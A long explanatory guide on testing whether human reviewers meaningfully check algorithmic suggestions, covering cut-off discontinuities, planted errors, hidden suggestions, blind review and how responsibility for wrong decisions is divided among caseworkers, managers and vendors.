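If one reviewer overrides 2% of suggestions and another 20%, at least one of them may be doing the job badly. The comparison is fair only if they receive similar cases, which is easiest to arrange by assigning cases at random. An organisation that sends difficult claims to its most experienced staff should expect them to override more.

Chance alone can also produce large differences. If ten equally good reviewers each handle 100 claims and override 10% on average, their rates could easily range from 5% to 15%. Real differences are easier to tell from chance in a few months' data than in a weekly ranking of reviewers.

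Even a real difference in override rates doesn't show which reviewer is better. A reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations might be accepting nearly everything by routine, or might be the only one who checks before overriding. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires.

It is useful to find out which facts lead each reviewer to override the system. The less accurate bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested. In a survey, they also placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. An organisation could train reviewers on differences like these.

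### Looking for a jump at the cut-off

Another test compares decisions just above and just below the software's cutoff, and it works even if nobody knows which decisions were right. Suppose the agency's software marks every claim that scores 70 or more "refuse" and every claim below 70 "pay". Claims scoring 69 and 70 should be almost equally doubtful, so reviewers who rely on the evidence should refuse them at almost the same rate. If they refuse 25% of claims at 69 and 65% at 70, the label probably caused the 40-percentage-point jump.

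Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*. They fit a trend to the final decisions on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two trends where they meet it:

**jump = refusal rate just above the cut-off − refusal rate just below it**

If reviewers ignore the label, the jump should be close to zero. If they always follow it, the jump is 100 points.

The test assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off. If claims scoring 70 or more also go to a stricter team, the jump combines the effects of the team and the label. The test also assumes that nobody can move a case across the cut-off. A clerk who enters the answers behind a score might slightly alter one to keep a claimant at 69. An unusual cluster of cases just below the cut-off would suggest this.

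The score can also cause difficulties. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) points out that some algorithms produce only a few distinct scores, which may leave no cases close to the cut-off, and that when places are limited, the recommendation for one person can depend on who else applied. An employer that marks the top 200 "progress" would therefore need to measure each applicant's distance from the cut-off within that vacancy. The result applies only to borderline cases. Reviewers' decisions could show no jump at a cut-off of 70 even if they approved every claim scoring 10 without opening it.

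A jump can be legitimate. Policy may require different treatment above the threshold, such as an extra document that some claimants can't supply. A reviewer who sees only the label "high risk" also has good reason to respond to it, since high-risk cases are riskier on average and the reviewer can't tell which ones barely qualified. Some reviewers may also use the suggestion to break ties. But a reviewer who can see both the score and the file has less excuse for treating scores of 69 and 70 very differently.

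### Kentucky's bail judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) applies a version of this test to about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. A checklist gave each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24, and a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants scoring below 14 and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

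After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. But along with the recommendation, the label changed at the cut-off of 14, from "moderate" to "high", and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%.

Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was already 6.5 percentage points. Albright subtracted this from the later jump and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% for borderline cases, since only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail. The earlier jump is less certain than the later one because it comes from less than three months of data.

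The estimate is harder to interpret because officers didn't have to tell the judge the risk level before the law, and the court data don't show when they did. If some judges heard it only because of the law, part of the 6.2 points reflects that new information. Albright used another cut-off, between low and moderate risk, to estimate that judges had used the levels in about 80% of earlier cases, and lowered the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 30% and 40%. A log of what each judge heard would have made this adjustment unnecessary.

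Albright's explanation for these results is that a judge who releases someone on the law's recommendation will get less of the blame if that person commits a crime, and so becomes more willing to take the risk. Judges could respond this way while still thinking about each case, so the results don't show that they stopped. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so the policy was meant to produce a jump in this direction. Judges also still demanded money bail or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. An auditor who looked only at that override rate would have concluded that the recommendation had little influence.

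## Testing reviewers with planted errors and hidden suggestions

An organisation can log its reviewers' decisions without learning whether they would catch a wrong suggestion, because it often doesn't know which suggestions were wrong. To find out, it can plant errors in the work it gives them, hide the suggestion on some items, have a second person decide without seeing the suggestion, or read some of the items that ranked too low for anyone to see.

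### Planting errors in normal work

A *planted error* is a test item with a suggestion known to be wrong, placed in a reviewer's normal work. The invented benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. Choose a mistake the software really makes, such as treating a one-off payment as monthly income. Decisions the agency has reversed are a good source.
2. Create a fictitious claimant with a full set of documents, at least one of which shows that the suggestion is wrong. Check that a colleague who sees the file without the suggestion gets the right answer.
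3. Put the claim in the normal queue, and block any letter or payment that the decision would trigger.
4. Record whether the reviewer corrects the suggestion, accepts it or passes the claim to a colleague.
5. Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards, and leave the claim out of the agency's statistics.

The agency should also plant fictitious claims with correct suggestions. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks, and reviewers might learn that any odd-looking file contains an error.

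Even a small test can show that a review isn't working. If a reviewer catches none of 20 planted errors, the 95% upper limit on their catch rate is about 14%, because a reviewer who catches 14% of such errors would have only a 5% chance of missing all 20. If they catch none of 60, the limit is about 5%. For a reviewer who misses all *n* planted errors, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Middling results are much less precise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If five reviewers get 20 errors each and together catch 60 of the 100, the range for the team is about 50% to 70%. The agency can therefore judge the review as a whole long before it can fairly compare two reviewers.

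The agency's five reviewers read 150 claims a day between them. If 5% of these had planted errors, each reviewer would see 20 such claims in about 14 working days and 60 in about 40. The team would spend about 90 minutes a day on them, plus the time for fictitious claims with correct suggestions.

The catch rate applies only to the kinds of error the agency planted. Planting errors can also raise the catch rate. If the software is normally wrong on 1% of claims, adding errors to another 5% makes them about six times as common, and people are better at finding things they see often. The agency would get a more accurate figure by planting fewer errors over a longer period, or it could run the tests permanently to keep reviewers more vigilant.

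### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports plant test items partly to get this extra vigilance. Real bombs are so rare that baggage screeners would otherwise almost never see one. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

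The 88% figure may overstate performance. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays and 8% of images of bags. A screener could learn to spot the flaws and score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

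This method suits casework, but screeners' hit rate doesn't predict how well caseworkers would do. A screener has to find a threat in one image, whereas a caseworker has to contradict a suggestion, and often has to open a document that isn't on the screen to do so.

### Fictitious cases in a forensic laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, runs tests that look more like casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division submits cases with invented names and known answers as if a police officer had sent them. The target is 5% of each section's monthly casework.

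By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of these cases, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. Disguising tests seems worthwhile because laboratories in a 1977 study, cited by Hundl and colleagues, made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

However, whether a score is perfect depends on what the laboratory counts. In one case a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, but the drug analysis was still satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 test cases, but called about 40% of comparisons inconclusive, and 74% when the items were fired from different guns. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of these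 answers were reasonable. But a caseworker who passed every difficult claim to a colleague would also make no errors, so the agency should count "unsure" separately from right and wrong answers.

### Hidden defects in an AI agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people miss planted errors. In the experiment, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers tracked participants' gaze with special glasses and logged their actions.

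Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, often because they reran an existing example or just asked the agent to check its work. In the other 9, they had the evidence but misread it or failed to fix the problem. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, which made time a better sign of whether someone would find a defect than gaze, which was unreliable.

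Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain. Detection rates ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, so equally skilled reviewers can get very different scores if they receive different planted errors.

These were short exercises, and most participants weren't experts, so the 39% figure doesn't transfer to a benefits office. The breakdown of the misses is more useful. If a caseworker accepts a planted error, the log can show whether they opened the document that contradicted it. A caseworker who never opened it may need more time or better training, but one who opened it, noted the discrepancy and still accepted the suggestion may be afraid to disagree.

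The fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool amounted to an accidental test of this kind. Screeners sent investigators 66% of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those flagged in error. Some of that 57% may have deserved investigation anyway because of what the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that studying such errors in a randomised trial would not be ethically feasible. That is a good reason to plant errors only in fictitious cases.

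### Hiding the suggestion on a random share of items

Planted errors don't reveal how much the software's ordinary suggestions influence reviewers. To measure this, the agency can hide the suggestion on a random share of real claims while the software continues to log it. Then:

**influence = agreement rate with the suggestion shown − agreement rate with it hidden**

Suppose the agency hides the suggestion on 10% of claims for 20 working days, or 300 of 3,000 claims. Suppose also that reviewers agree with the software on 93% of claims when they can see its suggestion and 78% when they can't. Showing the suggestion has then raised agreement by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

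The agency should assign claimants to groups by a random draw that staff can't predict or influence. Claimants who claim again should stay in the same group, so that reviewers don't remember a score from last time. The test can't show what reviewers would do if the software had never existed, because they may have learned to judge claims the way it scores them. They may also take more care when they notice that the suggestion is missing.

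### Judges and child protection staff without the score

Several US courts and child protection agencies have run this test on real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk tool, only when the case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points and did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

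Accuracy was hard to measure because only released defendants show how they behave on release. Angelova and colleagues met the same problem, known as *selective labels*, with bail judges. But random assignment had given both groups a similar mix of defendants. If, in one group, the judge released 5 fewer people per 100 who then stayed out of trouble, the judge must have demanded unnecessary bail from about 5 more. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total in either.

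A larger trial in Utah covered 9,855 cases, which judges decided from documents without a hearing. The judges were much stricter than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. By these figures, overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. The tool changed agreement by about 6 points in both Utah and Dane County, but agreement with the score shown was 48% in Utah and 75.5% in Dane County. An auditor who looked only at those two rates would have wrongly concluded that the tool had far more influence in Dane County.

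A tool can be useful even if it changes agreement only slightly. *Better Together* (2026), by Grimon and Mills (not the recruitment study of the same name), describes a trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. Child protection teams decided whether to investigate families, either with or without seeing a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers assigned whole households to a group, and the workers knew about the trial.

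Showing teams the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing investigations overall or for children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, staff had more time to consider what had changed. A test that measured only whether staff followed the score would have missed this benefit.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see the risk score, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. An organisation that tests reviewers by hiding suggestions should therefore compare what happened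 to people as well as what reviewers decided.

### How far a suggestion moves one reviewer

If reviewers record a judgement before they see the suggestion and another afterwards, the organisation can calculate the *weight of advice*:

**weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)**

Suppose a caseworker rates the risk in a case at 40 out of 100. The software then suggests 80, and the caseworker settles on 70. The weight given to the advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.75, so the caseworker moved three-quarters of the way to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means the caseworker kept the original rating, and 1 means they adopted the software's.

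A weight of 0.75 on the software's suggestion can be right if the software is much more accurate than the caseworker. Suppose the caseworker's ratings are typically off by 20 points and the software's by 10, and their errors are independent. The best weight for the software is then 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8. Combining the two judgements at that weight cuts the typical error to about 9 points. If the error sizes were swapped, the best weight for the software would be 0.2.

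The organisation should therefore compare the weights for good and bad advice. A reviewer who gives correct suggestions a weight of 0.75 and planted errors 0.2 can tell them apart, but one who gives both 0.75 can't. The measure works badly when the initial judgement is close to the advice, because a change of a few points can produce a very large weight. It is undefined when the two are equal. It also needs a numerical judgement, so for yes-or-no decisions the organisation can instead count how often reviewers switch to the software's answer.

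### Blind review by a second person

A *blind review* is a decision made by someone who has not seen the suggestion. The agency could take 100 claims where reviewers accepted the suggestion, remove the suggestion and the first decision, and give the files to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer decides 20 differently, a third person can examine those 20 without knowing who gave which answer. If the third person finds the suggestion wrong in 12, the reviewers probably accepted wrong suggestions in about 12% of the sampled claims (range roughly 6% to 20%).

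This test uses real cases, so it can find errors that nobody thought to plant. It will miss errors that both reviewers make, such as trusting the same forged payslip. Some disagreement is also normal, and the agency should measure the normal rate by giving some files to two reviewers who don't see the software's suggestions. If those two disagree on 18% of claims, a 20% disagreement rate in the test doesn't suggest that the first reviewers relied too much on the software.

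In Houston, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hides them in selected cases. The two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of the 40 such cases that Hundl and colleagues report. They agreed after discussion every time, but that doesn't prove the agreed conclusions were right. The second examiners also knew the check was blind, which may have made them more careful.

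### Reading a sample of the applications nobody read

None of these tests would help the 800 applicants whose applications the hypothetical employer never opened. The employer could pick 100 of those applications at random and have a recruiter read them, which would take 5 hours at 3 minutes each. It should mix them with applications from the top 200 and hide all the ranks, so that the recruiter doesn't expect the unopened ones to be poor.

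If 8 of the 100 meet the employer's standard for an interview, the estimate for all 800 is 64 people, with a range of roughly 33 to 120. If 90 of the top 200 also meet the standard, the ranking is clearly useful, since 45% of them qualify compared with about 8% of the rest. But about 64 of the 154 qualified applicants, or 42%, are in the part of the list that nobody reads.

Even if none of the 100 qualified, about 24 of the 800 could still be qualified. A sample of 100 is also too small to show whether the ranking undervalues a particular group, such as people with career breaks. The employer could combine samples from several vacancies or read more applications from that group. Banks can test below their thresholds in the same way, but they learn little about the bottom of the list from a sample taken just below the cut-off.

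The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already combines this kind of sampling with hidden scores. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, employees who check requests for advance payments receive both high-risk requests and a random control group. They don't see a risk rating and aren't told that the model made the referral. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a similar mixture for a system that scores benefit claimants.

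The department says its model for advances is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample. That comparison relies on the employees' decisions, so its accuracy depends on their judgement. The department hasn't published how many referrals come from the control group. If nearly all referrals are high-risk, employees may still expect fraud whenever they open one.

### Protecting claimants and staff

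A test item must never put a real person at a disadvantage. Houston keeps the DNA profiles from its test items out of the national database, and tells police officers when it has used their names on a fictitious request. An employer should likewise ensure that a fictitious applicant doesn't take a real applicant's interview place. If a sample of unread applications turns up 8 good candidates, the employer should consider them for interview, even if that means extending the timetable.

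Hiding suggestions on real cases carries some risk because the suggestions may be useful. In the Colorado trial, children in the group without the score had more admissions for injuries. The trial was justifiable because nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help, and the tool became available for every child at the end. An organisation running such a trial should set an end date and a threshold for stopping early. It shouldn't hide flags that may be the only warning of immediate danger, such as those on urgent messages from claimants. It can test those flags with fictitious messages or closed cases instead.

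Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain how they recognised the test, and the laboratory uses their answers to make later tests more realistic. An organisation shouldn't discipline anyone over a single miss or compare people who received errors of different difficulty. If a reviewer has 4.5 minutes for a claim that takes 12 minutes to read, their misses are mostly evidence of understaffing.

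Someone independent of the vendor and the reviewers' line manager should choose the test items and mark the results. The vendor wants the software to look accurate and the manager wants the team to look careful, so both have reason to prefer easy errors. Houston's quality division, for example, reports directly to executive management. The vendor can supply a list of known faults without deciding which ones to use. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, but an agency that plants a few errors a week in one type of claim could manage with fewer.

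The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check on whether reviewers' input is meaningful. It also advises organisations to document the sample size and acceptable error rate, report the results to senior management, and consider a fallback if reviewers find a serious problem with the system.

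### What to do with the results

An organisation should decide how it will respond to the results before testing starts, since it may be tempted to lower the standard after a bad result. It will usually need more than one test to find the cause of a problem. For example, reviewers who miss planted errors might have too little time or too little information, and retraining would not fix either problem.

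| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most planted errors and leave most correct suggestions alone | The review works for the errors tested | Continue, and vary the errors |
| One reviewer misses errors that colleagues catch on the same items | A gap in that person's skill or attention | Retrain on those errors, then retest with at least 20 new items |
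| Everyone misses the same kind of error | The screen hides the relevant fact, or nobody has learned to look for it | Show the source document, train the whole team and ask the vendor to fix the fault |
| Reviewers catch errors on quiet days and miss them on busy ones | Too little time | Reduce the caseload or add staff before retraining anyone |
| Reviewers note the discrepancy but accept the suggestion | They lack authority or fear the consequences of disagreeing | Change the approval rules, targets or management |
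| Reviewers reject correct and wrong suggestions equally often | They can't tell which suggestions to trust | Give them better evidence, or narrow their discretion and treat the decisions as automated |
| Decisions are more accurate, or people fare better, with the suggestion shown | The suggestion helps | Keep showing it, and continue planting errors |
| Decisions are less accurate with the suggestion shown | The suggestion misleads reviewers | Stop showing it, and recheck past decisions |
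| A random sample finds many good applicants or urgent cases below the cut-off | The ranking or the cut-off is excluding the wrong people | Read further down the list, add random items to each day's work and reconsider the people affected |
| Reviewers still catch almost nothing after retraining, with enough time and information | The human review exists only on paper | Stop claiming that a person decides; use the software only if it is accurate and lawful without review, and otherwise withdraw it |

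## Dividing responsibility between the reviewer and those who set up the review

A planted-error test can show that a caseworker misses most wrong suggestions, but not who should answer for the missed errors. She may have been careless, or her manager may have given her 40 seconds for files that take 12 minutes to read. Many organisations decide this in advance by saying that the software only suggests, so the reviewer is accountable.

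### Four things "accountable" can mean

Suppose the invented benefits agency's software mistakes a one-off payment for monthly income and suggests refusing a claim. A caseworker accepts, and a family goes two months without money. The claimant could ask for four things:

- an explanation of why the agency refused the claim;
- an admission that a particular person deserves blame;
- compensation for the missed payments and what they led to, such as rent arrears;
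- a change to the process, so that the same thing doesn't happen to someone else.

Different people can be responsible for explaining a decision, improving the process, paying compensation and taking the blame. A head of service who started last week owes the claimant an explanation and a better process, but deserves no blame for earlier mistakes. The agency can owe compensation even if everyone acted reasonably. A caseworker who approves a correct refusal without opening the file deserves criticism, although the claimant has lost nothing.

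In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat responsibility as answerability. An organisation can reasonably ask a reviewer to explain what she did with a case. A problem arises when it later treats that duty to explain as proof that she deserves the blame.

### The "only suggests" argument

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

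1. Whoever makes the final choice is responsible for the outcome.
2. The software never makes the final choice, because a reviewer does.
3. Therefore the reviewer alone must answer for the outcome.

The first premise leaves out control and knowledge. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts of the action, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. These resemble the conditions for an effective review, but here they determine whether blame is fair. A caseworker who makes the final choice lacks the necessary knowledge if the screen hides the bank statement. Even a caseworker who has that knowledge lacks control if they may correct dates but not results.

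The second premise is true only of the 200 applications the recruiter read. Nobody opened the other 800, so no reviewer made any choice about those applicants. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) observes that technology can influence people's choices, and the ranking may have influenced the recruiter's. But influence alone doesn't excuse anyone. A recruiter who read an application, had time to think and could have accepted it is responsible for rejecting it, whatever its rank.

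Even if both premises were true, it wouldn't follow that the reviewer alone is responsible. The argument needs a third premise, that only one person can be responsible for an outcome, and this is the weakest of the three. A manager can be responsible for setting an absurd daily target while a caseworker is also responsible for ignoring a file she had time to read. Software can't deserve blame, but everyone who built, bought or configured it can still be responsible.

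### Whether learning software leaves nobody to blame

Matthias argues that sometimes no one is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

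He also considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. He says nobody would need the software if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. The same objection applies to an employer that buys ranking software because it can't read 10,000 applications, then says that a recruiter checks them all. The objection is weaker where software only gathers evidence or helps staff choose what to look at first.

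The gap is also narrower than Matthias suggests. A manager can find out how many claims the software gets wrong, even without being able to predict which ones. If 5% of the agency's 120 suggested refusals a day are wrong, a manager who leaves no time to check them can expect about six wrongful refusals a day. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a given result is right, but not knowing which six people will be wrongly refused is a poor excuse. A scoring tool that stays fixed between updates is also easier to test than a lift system that changes every day.

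### Many hands, and the managers who chose the quota

Responsibility can be hard to place when many people contribute to a decision, even if no learning software is involved. In a case where it is, a developer may have picked the training data, a procurement team bought the tool, a head of service set the cut-off, a finance director reduced staffing and a caseworker clicked "accept". Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands. He proposes judging each official separately, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

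Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, works through the excuses that people in organisations offer:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one caseworker, it excuses each of her colleagues in turn, and nobody is responsible.
- "I didn't know." An executive doesn't have to foresee the specific mistake. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast.
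- "I had no choice." This usually means that someone else set the options. The person still answers for what they did with the options they had.

The second reply supports the view that there is no gap, because managers chose the tool and the quotas. That view seems right for most of the cases in earlier sections. Bank of America's managers, for example, had test results showing what their cut-off missed. The view fails where managers couldn't reasonably have known of a fault, such as when a vendor conceals one that competent testing wouldn't reveal. The vendor then deserves the blame. If the vendor had also tested properly and missed the fault, perhaps nobody does. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and notes that society bears the cost of such accidents. Even if nobody is to blame, the claimant whose benefit stopped would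 still be owed an explanation, compensation and a better process.

Blaming only the organisation isn't enough either, since it treats the person who set the quota the same as the person who objected to it. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately naming no one at fault. He argues that an inquiry that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for whoever makes those decisions next.

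### Why blame lands on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified the pedestrian,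 and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, while the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Elish doesn't claim that these operators did everything right, and a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and lawsuits blamed its software and manufacturer. Investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident.

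Most wrongful rejections get no publicity, and an applicant at rank 640 never learns what happened, so the usual danger in hiring is that nobody is held accountable. If a case does reach the newspapers, the log will contain the name of the recruiter who clicked "reject". It should also contain the name of whoever set the cut-off and the daily target, or the evidence will implicate only the recruiter.

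*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Elish's idea to a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in six usable hours. The book treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and says that no court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the organisation the system acts for.

### When human review makes a bad tool acceptable

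*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that most research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. In Green's account, the promise of review makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

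His clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief. He called the investigation sloppy and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. But the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Given that error rate, he should have made sure that no officer could arrest someone on a match alone. The detective should still have looked for other evidence.

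Green also points out that organisations use the "only suggests" argument selectively. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a second opinion when critics objected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision. Similarly, an employer that credits its software with better hires can't also claim the software has no effect on who gets hired.

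People can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green himself mentions Allegheny's screeners, who overrode many wrong scores. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but the argument about blame doesn't depend on it, because even an excellent reviewer didn't choose the tool. Green would require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A private employer has no equivalent of a public vote, but its board could demand the same evidence.

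### Three reviewers who accept the same wrong refusal

Suppose three caseworkers each accept the refusal described earlier, in which the software counted a one-off payment as monthly income. The first had 12 minutes and didn't open the bank statement. The second had 40 seconds, because her manager expected 540 files in a six-hour day. The third read everything, but the statement in the file belonged to another claimant with the same name and showed the payment arriving every month.

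| | Had time, didn't look | Had 40 seconds | Looked, but the file was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The caseworker, for not opening the statement | The manager, for the target | The caseworker, for what she saw; the records team, for how it got there |
| Who deserves blame | The caseworker, and her manager if the log showed a habit | The manager, and anyone senior who approved the target knowing how long files take | Whoever misfiled the statement, if careless; possibly nobody |
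| Who compensates | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Who fixes the process | The team manager | Whoever controls staffing and targets | The records team, and the vendor if its software matched the files by name |

The agency should compensate the claimant in all three cases because the family lost the same amount each time. Whether the law requires this is a separate question.

One can judge the blame by supposing that each caseworker's most careful colleague had taken her place. Only the first claimant would then have been paid. This test differs from the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it depends on what a careful person could have done, not on what a typical person would do.

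The second caseworker is the hardest to judge. She could not meet the target of 540 files a day without skipping evidence, though her manager might say that nobody told her to skip it. She could still have marked the file "unsure", if the screen allowed it, or told her manager in writing that the work was impossible. If the error was obvious on the first screen, 40 seconds was enough to catch it. She also shouldn't sign 540 statements a day saying that she has considered all the evidence. But if she could lose her job for complaining, she deserves much less blame for staying quiet than the manager does for setting the target.

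### How people judge someone who followed or rejected the advice

Reviewers respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they deserve. The best experiments on this are about doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a much larger one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and doctors.

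| The doctor's decision | 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 248 German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give the non-standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

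In every group, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating. That doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice, so the fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. Among Americans in 2020, doctors who followed the AI were rated about 1.2 points higher than those who rejected its advice, whichever dose the patient received. In 2023 the difference was about 0.4 points. The drop could reflect changing attitudes or differences between the samples. The pattern was less consistent among Germans, and rejecting unusual advice did not clearly protect the doctor in any group.

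These results suggest why a reviewer might accept a suggestion she doubts, although the participants judged a written story and a benefits office has no equivalent of a standard dose. Suppose a caseworker expects twice as much blame for a harmful override as for a harmful acceptance. If she thinks a suggestion has a 60% chance of being wrong, her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting it and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding it. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would accept any suggestion unless she thought it was more than two-thirds likely to be wrong.

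The incentive is probably stronger in hiring. If a recruiter overrides a rejection and the new employee fails, everyone can see who made the choice, but nobody finds out if the recruiter accepts a wrongful rejection. This is another reason for supervisors to check acceptances as often as overrides.

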